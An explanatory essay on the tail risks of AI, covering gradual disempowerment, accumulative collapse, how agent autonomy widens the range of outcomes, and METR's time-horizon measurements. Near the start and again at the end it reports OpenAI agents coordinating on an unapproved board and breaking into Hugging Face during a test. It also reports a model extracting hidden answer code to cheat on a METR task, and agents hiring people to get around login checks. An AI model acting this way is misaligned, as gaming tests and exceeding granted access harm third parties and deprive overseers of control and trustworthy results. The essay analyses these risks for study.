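This argument does not fully answer people who worry about the tail, because it describes what Narayanan and Kapoor call the median outcome. They give no probabilities for other outcomes and leave out military AI. Someone could agree that AI will most likely spread as slowly as electricity did and still see a 1% chance of disaster as the main concern. A critic who thinks their policy advice may be right makes the related point in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make it similar to earlier technologies.

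Narayanan and Kapoor discuss catastrophes in which AI acts against its developers' intentions. They call this risk speculative because nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and research might settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, no measurement could settle whether a nuclear war will happen in the next ten years.

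In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, disputes the idea that people should label a risk speculative and then give it lower priority. The group is right that the label alone doesn't justify this. Until measurements show whether a collision will happen, a 2% chance of one has the same expected toll as a 2% chance of an equally deadly war. The distinction between speculative and other risks is more useful for deciding what to do first, since research is especially valuable when it could show that a danger doesn't exist.

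Slow adoption also offers little protection against criminals. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor stress that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change how it works. They say the risk from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. For years, automated tools have found software flaws far faster than people can. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defence. During the transition, however, early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage.

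Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to the best models would gain only a few months, because freely available models are at most a few months behind. They think governments should use any such delay to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended systems. They concede that the American government has done little of this, since it requires new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies. Their case therefore depends on governments becoming better at ordinary policymaking before a serious attack.

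In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a system. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in some fields, such as cybersecurity. They still think known methods would have prevented the break-in, but no longer think those methods are enough for more capable agents. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and favour standards for how the companies run themselves and more research on control.

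They also think events have supported their view that warning signs will come before serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public found out while the damage was still small. This is evidence against a sudden catastrophe with no warning, but it is little help in predicting what comes next. Researchers who fear a loss of control would also expect early failures to be clumsy, because they expect agents to become better at concealing their reasoning over time. How companies respond will be better evidence, because the case for ordinary controls depends on people learning from small failures.

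### How much future is there to save?

Many people who put preventing extinction first count future generations too. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, argues that this reasoning conflicts with their belief that the risk is high. If humanity avoids extinction this century but faces the same danger in every later century, it probably won't last long enough to have a vast future.

Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. Humanity then lasts about 1/r centuries on average, which is 100 centuries if the risk is 1% but only 5 if it is 20%. Lowering this century's risk by d adds d/r centuries to the average. Halving a 20% risk this century therefore adds 0.1/0.2, or half a century. Halving a 1% risk also adds half a century, because the smaller reduction protects a longer future. Removing this century's risk entirely adds only one century, whatever the risk was.

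If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years, one century still amounts to 10 billion lives, though that is far fewer than the trillions of future lives that defenders often count. At a constant risk of 20% per century, extinction this century would kill the 8 billion people now alive and prevent about 50 billion later births. If preventing someone from being born is as bad as a death, which many philosophers deny, the break-even chance of extinction falls from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 116,000. With a future of 10,000 centuries, it would fall to about 1 in 200 million.

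The main reply is that the danger may be temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. Ord and others hope that the risk will fall sharply once humanity gets through this period. The table shows how many more centuries humanity would last on average if it survives this one, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and then falls permanently to a lower level.

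| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 1 in 10,000 per century |
|---|---|---|
| This century only | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 centuries | 44 | 4,100 |
| 10 centuries | 18 | 1,350 |
| 20 centuries | 6.4 | 150 |
| 50 centuries | 5.0 | 5.2 |

The reply works only if the danger ends fairly soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good reason to expect both. Settling other planets would help against asteroids but might not help against an AI system that could follow people there. Defenders can answer that AI under human control might itself make the world much safer, by detecting new diseases or preventing wars. If so, surviving the arrival of advanced AI could be worth far more than one century, but defenders would need evidence that the protection would last.

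Some precautions might also reduce the risk in every later century. If AI accounted for half of a constant 20% risk per century and people removed that danger permanently, the expected length of the future would double from 5 centuries to 10. Later centuries might also be better than this one. Thorstad considers a case in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. With a 20% risk per century, removing this century's risk is then worth about five times the value of the present century. Both possibilities make prevention more valuable, but neither makes the expected value of the future nearly unlimited as long as the risk stays high.

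Thorstad's objection does not affect the version of the argument that counts only people alive today. A 1% chance of extinction has an expected toll of 80 million deaths even if humanity would otherwise have died out a century later.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

One critic argues in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that a focus on extinction distracts from harms people can already observe. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) blames the AI industry for setting the terms of the debate. It argues that warnings about AI's terrible power also advertise it, and that journalists ignore critics who question the whole story. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI develops like earlier technologies, job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free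 press will matter more than catastrophes.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in three online survey experiments, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, from the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about how much various AI risks worried them.

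In experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. The samples were large enough that a substantial drop in concern would probably have been visible, so the experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that reading about extinction makes people care less about discrimination.

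The experiments can't show what happens to budgets or laws. A participant can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a government can't spend the same money twice, and a parliament has limited time for debate. Participants also read only a few headlines, not years of news coverage, and they were not the ministers, editors and research funders who decide what gets attention. To test the stronger claim, researchers would need to compare what legislators and funders did about present harms before and after warnings of extinction became prominent, and separate the effect of the warnings from that of other changes. American state legislators introduced about 700 bills on AI in 2024, but that total doesn't show which bills they would have written without the warnings.

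Some policies, such as requiring companies to report accidents and protecting employees who expose wrongdoing, could help with both present harms and catastrophes. Others force a choice between the two, even if concern about catastrophes distracts nobody from present harms. Restricting powerful models to a few closely watched companies might reduce the chance that someone uses one to make a virus, but it would also give those companies more control over the economy, which Narayanan and Kapoor count among the harms to prevent.

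## The view that the main danger is gradual

Some researchers think that present harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe. People who argue over whether extinction distracts from present harms usually treat the two as separate dangers. Job losses, surveillance, fraud and careless automation might each be tolerable, but together they could leave society unable to cope with a shock. Or people could slowly lose their say over companies and governments that no longer need them. Someone looking for one rare, terrible event would miss both possibilities, and California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves them out.

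### How moderate harms could end in collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the usual scenario, in which one superintelligent system gains control of computers, factories and power grids too fast for anyone to stop it. In the accumulative scenario, many AI systems, none of which needs to be superintelligent, each damage some part of society. Damage in one part weakens others, and society becomes less able to recover, until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

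Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made people distrust the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh offers this as a thought experiment and gives no probability for it.

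A simple calculation shows why lost resilience matters. Suppose one shock arrives each year, and society can absorb any shock up to a certain size. The table gives the yearly chance of a shock too large to absorb as that capacity shrinks, first if shock sizes follow an exponential distribution and then if they follow a power law. In the exponential case, society can initially absorb a shock ten times the average size. The power-law case starts with the same yearly chance of a shock too large to absorb.

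| Capacity left | Exponential shocks | Power-law shocks, tail index 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 75% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 150 | 1 in 5,500 |
| 25% | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,400 |

The shocks are no larger in the bottom row than in the top one, so an analyst who studied only their size would miss the increase in danger. That danger rises 1,800-fold in the exponential case but only 16-fold under the power law, because shocks far beyond society's capacity were already more common there. Kasirzadeh's mechanism therefore makes the most difference where extreme shocks are rarest.

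Societies also repair themselves, and a model that ecologists use for fish stocks shows how repair can suddenly fail. A stock grows slowly when it is nearly full or nearly empty, and fastest when it is half full. Suppose a society's resilience behaves the same way and regrows by at most 5 percentage points a year. If AI causes harms that remove 4 points a year, resilience settles at 72% of its full level. If they remove 4.9 points, it settles at 57%, but a shock that pushes it below 43% starts a decline that repair alone can't stop. At 5.1 points, it falls to zero without any shock. However, even after resilience passes a tipping point, it recovers in this model if people reduce the harm in time.

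Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the real thresholds. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global but doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild, which an existential catastrophe also requires.

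### How failures spread

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies to AI the study of systems whose many interacting parts make the whole hard to predict. Failures in such systems can spread. A power cut, for example, can shut down internet equipment, which can then cause further power cuts. Feedback can also make a small error grow. Algorithms that predict house prices influence what buyers pay, and those prices become data for the next predictions. AI models likewise learn from text that earlier models wrote, including its mistakes.

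If each failure in a network causes b more on average, and b is below 1, a single failure starts a cascade that averages 1/(1-b) failures, including the first. That is 2 failures when b is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When b reaches 1, cascade sizes follow a power law with a tail index of 0.5, so the average is infinite unless the network is finite. A company that connects its AI agents to one more supplier raises b only slightly, but thousands of such decisions could produce a heavy tail without anyone building an unusually dangerous system. Engineers can lower b with circuit breakers and backup systems, and Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks from AI systems that have few connections to others.

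Proponents of this view argue that regulators may have to act on incomplete evidence because the damage from waiting can compound, while the burden of precautions usually grows steadily. If the damage doubles every week, a ten-week delay makes it about 1,000 times as large, but ten weeks of an unnecessary precaution are only ten times as burdensome as one week. The argument is strongest for fast cascades, because slow erosion gives people more time to learn before they act, provided they notice it.

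### Losing influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise without a sudden shock. People influence the economy, the state and culture when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that all three have always depended on human work and thought. If AI can do that work better and more cheaply, companies and governments can neglect people without harming themselves.

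In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. If AI took over most jobs, wages would shrink, and production would shift towards what the new owners of wealth, who might include AI systems, wanted. Competition, which Bengio and colleagues also worry about, could push managers to hand control to AI even if they would rather not.

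States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to "rentier states", which live largely on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not. Culture has a similar safeguard, since an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

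People might not suffer at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, they could be richer and safer than today while controlling less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer secure basic needs, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. The essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats the loss of human control as the baseline outcome, even if AI systems do what their users and developers want. On that view, the slow adoption that reassures Narayanan and Kapoor offers no protection, because each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

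### When would the loss become permanent?

A loss of influence alone isn't permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki use the term, because many people have lost their influence under dictatorships that later fell. Kulveit and colleagues don't identify when the loss becomes permanent, but their argument suggests that it does once people can no longer withhold anything that those in power need. If so, automating the army and police would matter more than automating offices, because a government with a loyal automated force could survive a general strike or an uprising.

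Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may not change course in time, partly because a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes. It could regulate what AI systems publish, but that would give officials more power over what voters believe. Change would also be harder because AI companies would have more money for lobbying and each country would fear falling behind its rivals.

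A reversal is still possible despite these pressures. Pensioners depend on the state but have considerable political influence. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, though it was one long before it found oil. The comparison with rentier states suggests that countries with strong institutions could keep them if they acted before their governments stopped needing taxpayers.

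People could also fail to notice the change until it is too late to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might give up authority to AI systems through steps too subtle to detect in time, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. Without a definition, estimates of when disempowerment would become irreversible rest mostly on assumptions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions as losing 8% of their capacity a year, a figure based partly on studies of organisations that outsourced their work. At that rate, capacity halves in about 8 years. The paper tests rates from 3% to 15%, which give halving times from about 23 years at the lowest rate to about 4 at the highest.

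### Would people keep control anyway?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that people would still own the companies, land and computers. Income that now goes to workers would go to owners, and governments could tax it. The result would be extreme inequality, with a few people holding most of the power, but humanity as a whole would not be powerless. The leaders of a few dominant countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI systems could warn them if they were losing it. The critique's guess is therefore that everyone losing power to AI that works as intended is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

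Defenders answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people who lose their savings today can still earn a living, which they couldn't do if their work were worthless. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. This example supports the defenders less than it seems to, because English kings noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

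The critic's argument about who would lose power last is convincing, but it is less comforting for everyone else. If a few hundred people kept control and eight billion permanently lost it, humanity would not strictly be disempowered, but most people would be no better off than if everyone had lost it. The critic accepts that competition and cultural change could cause this without anyone planning to seize power.

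The critic also thinks much of the work on this problem can safely wait, because a gradual danger becomes easier to understand as it develops, and better AI could help with the response. This depends on whether people would still be able to act once they understood the danger. In the scenario the critic considers most plausible, they might not want to, because users come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks, while the minority who insist on truthful systems lose market share and influence.

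Others doubt that people would be so passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but almost none that makes them better. People displaced by technology have fought back before, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

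History gives more reason to expect resistance than to expect it to succeed. The Luddites' revolt, for example, had little lasting effect on the spread of machinery. Differences between countries could preserve alternatives or put pressure on cautious countries to catch up. Jedlička concludes that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden and serious social conflict. If so, resistance would make a smooth loss of control less likely but could create new dangers.

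### Is this still tail risk?

A loss distribution can include a slow loss of influence as well as a sudden disaster if it covers a long enough period. An analysis that adds up separate events can still be wrong if it treats them as independent.

Suppose a thousand moderate harms each have a 10% chance of occurring in the next decade. If they are independent, about 100 will occur, and the chance of more than 200 is practically zero. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that courts, regulators and the press stop working properly, which would raise the chance of each harm to 50%. There is then a 5% chance of about 500 harms, although no single harm is more severe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) accordingly treats gradual loss of control as a product of interactions among many agents, where nobody can trace the harm to any one agent.

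If risk accumulates, analysts therefore need to measure society's capacity to absorb events rather than the size of each event. In the strongest version of gradual disempowerment, losing control is the most likely outcome. If so, it isn't a tail risk, and the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on an argument about small probabilities.

### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the money they spend without supervision and the share of popular culture they produce. A rise in these figures would show that people were handing over work, which critics also expect, but not that the results served people less well. Rising wages wouldn't rule out the danger, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse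 before it has taken over all of them.

Data from individual users are only loosely related to the theory. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, for signs that relying on it could make people's beliefs, values or actions less their own. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases, though the rate rose over time. The study measures the potential for such harm in single conversations, which it distinguishes from the more permanent and widespread loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

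Comparisons between countries would be a better test. The theory would gain support if governments that came to rely on taxes from AI companies then ignored voters more often than similar governments that did not rely on them. It would lose support if workers' share of income fell sharply and voters still won higher taxes on AI profits, better public services and limits on automated policing. Attempts to reverse automation would be especially informative, such as a city trying to put human officials back in charge of its welfare office after finding the automated decisions unfair. If cities could do this whenever they chose, that would count against the claim that the change is permanent. Repeated failures would be an early warning if they happened because the trained staff had gone, the suppliers had too much influence or neighbouring cities were using savings from automation to cut taxes.

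## Does more autonomy widen the range of outcomes?

Whether people fear a sudden catastrophe or a slow loss of influence, they usually expect AI systems to act with less and less human involvement. More autonomy lets an agent reach more outcomes, but it doesn't necessarily make very large losses more likely, because most of the new outcomes may be harmless and people make mistakes too.

### How autonomy extends an agent's reach

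In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) prefer to describe agents by what they have permission to change, how long their goals and permissions last, and how directly their actions affect the world outside a test. Companies often describe agents only as more or less autonomous, which treats autonomy as a single scale.

Longer sequences of actions let an agent do more because steps can combine. For example, an agent with permission to read staff records and send emails might email the records to a customer. Zhu and Cai warn that a series of permitted actions can add up to a result nobody would have permitted. A filter that checks one action at a time won't catch this.

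What an agent has access to matters as much as the number of steps it can take. Even a model that only produces text has some influence if people act on its advice, and agents can now pay people to act for them. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a website where an agent can post a job, choose an applicant and release the payment. In a study they cite of 303 jobs on the site, about a third came through channels meant for software. The 303 jobs included requests for impersonation and for help getting around login checks. The study covers one site at one moment, so it is evidence that agents can hire people this way, but not that the practice is common.

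An agent that keeps its permissions on a live system, and not just its memory of past work, can go on changing that system after the rules have changed or the person who set it up has left. Sienicki and Sienicki note that running for a long time isn't dangerous in itself, since a long-running program can have very narrow limits and one brief action can do lasting damage.

Running many copies of an agent can widen the range of outcomes without changing the average. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies, one per customer, and each has a 0.1% chance on any day of deleting its customer's files. If the errors are independent, about ten customers lose their files each day, and more than 30 almost never do. If all the copies share a flaw triggered by the same rare event, nothing happens on 999 days out of 1,000 and all 10,000 customers lose their files on the remaining day, so the average is still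 ten a day.

Agents that cooperate can also pool their access and divide work that would be too much for one of them. In principle they can check each other's work, but Zhu and Cai warn that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, even when their owner gives them different roles. A review is also not independent if the reviewing agent relies on the same misleading information as the agent it is checking.

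### How the risk grows with each step

An agent with ten choices at every step can follow 100,000 (10^5) different sequences over five steps and 10 billion (10^10) over ten. These numbers are a poor measure of harm, because many different sequences end in the same state. Suppose each choice switches one of ten files between "draft" and "final". The order of the switches makes no difference, and switching a file twice undoes the change, so the 100,000 five-step sequences lead to only 382 different results, and the 10 billion ten-step sequences lead to 512. None of these results is very harmful. But if one of the ten choices were to publish every file, the agent could cause a serious leak in a single step.

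The chance of harm at each step is more useful. If it is 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful act over n steps is:

1 - 0.999^n

If each step has a 0.1% chance of a harmful act, the chance of at least one is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that nobody intervenes. If a check stops nine in ten harmful acts, the figure for 1,000 steps falls to 9.5%. Without independence, the chance over 1,000 steps could range from 0.1%, when a few runs contain all the harmful acts, to nearly 100%, when almost every run contains exactly one.

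The formula also leaves out how much damage each act does. A thousand steps contain one harmful act on average, whether an agent takes them in one run or in ten runs of 100. If a person checks the result after every 100 steps, an error can do damage for at most 100 steps. If nobody checks until step 1,000, the error can do damage for up to 1,000 steps, and later steps may build on it.

The effect is much stronger when damage spreads. Suppose that damage grows exponentially at a rate g per hour until somebody discovers and stops it, and that people discover it at a constant rate d, so discovery takes 1/d hours on average. The chance that the damage exceeds x times its starting size is then:

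S(x) = x^(-d/g)

Damage follows a power law with a tail index equal to the rate of discovery divided by the rate of spread. The table assumes that damage doubles every hour.

| Average time to discovery | Tail index | Share of expected loss from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.9 | 5% |
| 1 hour | 1.4 | 24% |
| 2 hours | 0.7 | The average loss is infinite |

Most damage doesn't keep growing. A deleted database is gone at once, and a computer worm eventually runs out of machines to infect. But where damage does spread, autonomy could turn ordinary errors into a heavy-tailed risk if agents work faster or people check on them less often, even if no single error becomes more likely.

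### The argument against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risk to people rises as they give up more control. They rank AI systems by how much the model decides and how much people still do.

| Type of system | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the program runs |
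| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to run a function | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing once it starts |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, industry surveys, news reports and research, and sorted the benefits and risks of agents under 14 headings. They conclude that more autonomy brings both benefits and risks in some of these areas, such as efficiency, and increases the risk in privacy, security and safety.

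Their central argument is that an agent that writes and runs its own code can create security holes its developers never foresaw, and may be able to override the limits they set. At the four lower levels, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, stop it from communicating with outsiders. People are also more likely to believe a wrong answer from a system that is usually right, which makes the risk worse.

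They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could offset human irrationality, and that very capable AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over even the most capable AI. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

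Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on examples and reasoning. They didn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm, or how much, so their review supports the claim that more things can go wrong but not that losses grow at any particular rate. The top level of their ranking also covers very different systems. In the text, they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but the ranking mentions only writing and running new code. Many programming agents do that inside a sealed copy of a project, which the owner can throw away if the work is bad. The argument is therefore much stronger against agents without limits than against code-writing agents in general.

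### Where autonomy could narrow the range

Although people prevented a disaster in 1980 by checking a machine, they also cause disasters that a machine would avoid. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that mood, hunger and lack of sleep don't cause agents to make mistakes, and that robots can defuse bombs in place of people. Handing a well-understood task to a reliable agent could remove a whole class of accidents.

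The average loss and the range of losses can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that 10,000 clerks each have a 0.3% chance a day of losing a customer's files, all for unrelated reasons, so that about 30 customers lose their files each day. Their employer replaces them with 10,000 AI agents that share one flaw, which makes every agent lose a customer's files on one day in a thousand. The average falls from 30 customers a day to ten, but the loss on the worst day in a thousand rises from about 50 customers to 10,000.

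Limiting an agent's permissions can keep the worst case small, even if the agent is very capable. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, an agent that can only read a database has no direct way to change it. An agent that can spend at most $500 a day can lose at most $1,000 over a weekend. Zhu and Cai argue that a laboratory system that runs only approved procedures, with safety cut-offs, may deserve more trust than a seemingly less powerful agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

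A limit on an agent's actions covers only the routes to harm that its designer thought of. A thousand agents that can each spend $500 a day can together lose $500,000 a day. An agent without access to a system can ask someone with access for help. The software that enforces a limit may also have flaws, which a more capable agent is more likely to find.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

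The best-known measurements of what agents can do come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, or sometimes 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

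In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170. The table adds a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR's Ajeya Cotra discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
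| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current figures differ somewhat from those from January. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is about twelve times the bottom. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the best agents can now do nearly all of METR's tasks and few of those tasks are very long. In January the set contained 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

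The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date. In the January estimates, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply it by 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024.

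*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are much less certain, because a consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence that horizons have grown exponentially is therefore much better than the evidence for the length of any single horizon.

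A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can safely work alone. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, since they have clear instructions and a computer can score the results. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to other fields, including self-driving and general computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields but very different horizons.

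A 50% chance of success is also far too low for most jobs where mistakes are dangerous. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It can be roughly estimated from the shape of the curve. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a hundredth of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is about seven minutes.

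Agents' failures are also not independent, although the step-by-step formula assumes they are. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails at a task once may therefore fail at it every time, and so may its copies.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's next update and includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse when a task needs judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

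Cheating makes the horizons harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model breaking task rules more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. OpenAI's lawyers and press team had to approve METR's summary before publication, but the finding that the model cheated is unflattering to OpenAI. That finding may be more relevant to tail risk than the horizon is, because the model got results by routes that the task designers had meant to rule out.

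### How companies use agents

Agents look less capable in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents at the company completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models.

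In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data of this kind to estimate 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's tasks. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a company's own experts can be much faster. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve.

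Companies use agents heavily despite their low success rates. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that agents' total running time rose from about 4 hours a day per researcher to about 46. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents' work a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September.

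Much of this growth comes from running agents side by side, so copying and cooperation may matter more now than very long runs. The figures come from one AI company, whose researchers are unusually heavy users, and the figures measure how much work agents do rather than what they have permission to change. Zhu and Cai reviewed research and technical documents up to August 2026 and found that the evidence that agents can act on more systems is stronger than the evidence that they finish tasks reliably or recover from errors.

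### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face combined several of these mechanisms. OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity abilities and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, and METR concluded that it was not mainly an attempt to steal the test's answers.

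The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during one of its tests. Damage that doubled every day would have grown 128-fold in that week.

Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise that the damage was small. The incident is strong evidence that agents can cooperate on a large scale and get past limits their developers relied on, but much weaker evidence about how severe such failures are likely to be. A test of attacking skills also rewards the abilities a break-in needs, so agents doing office work may be less likely to attempt one. But agents in ordinary use may hold real passwords and customer data, so they could do harm without breaking into anything.

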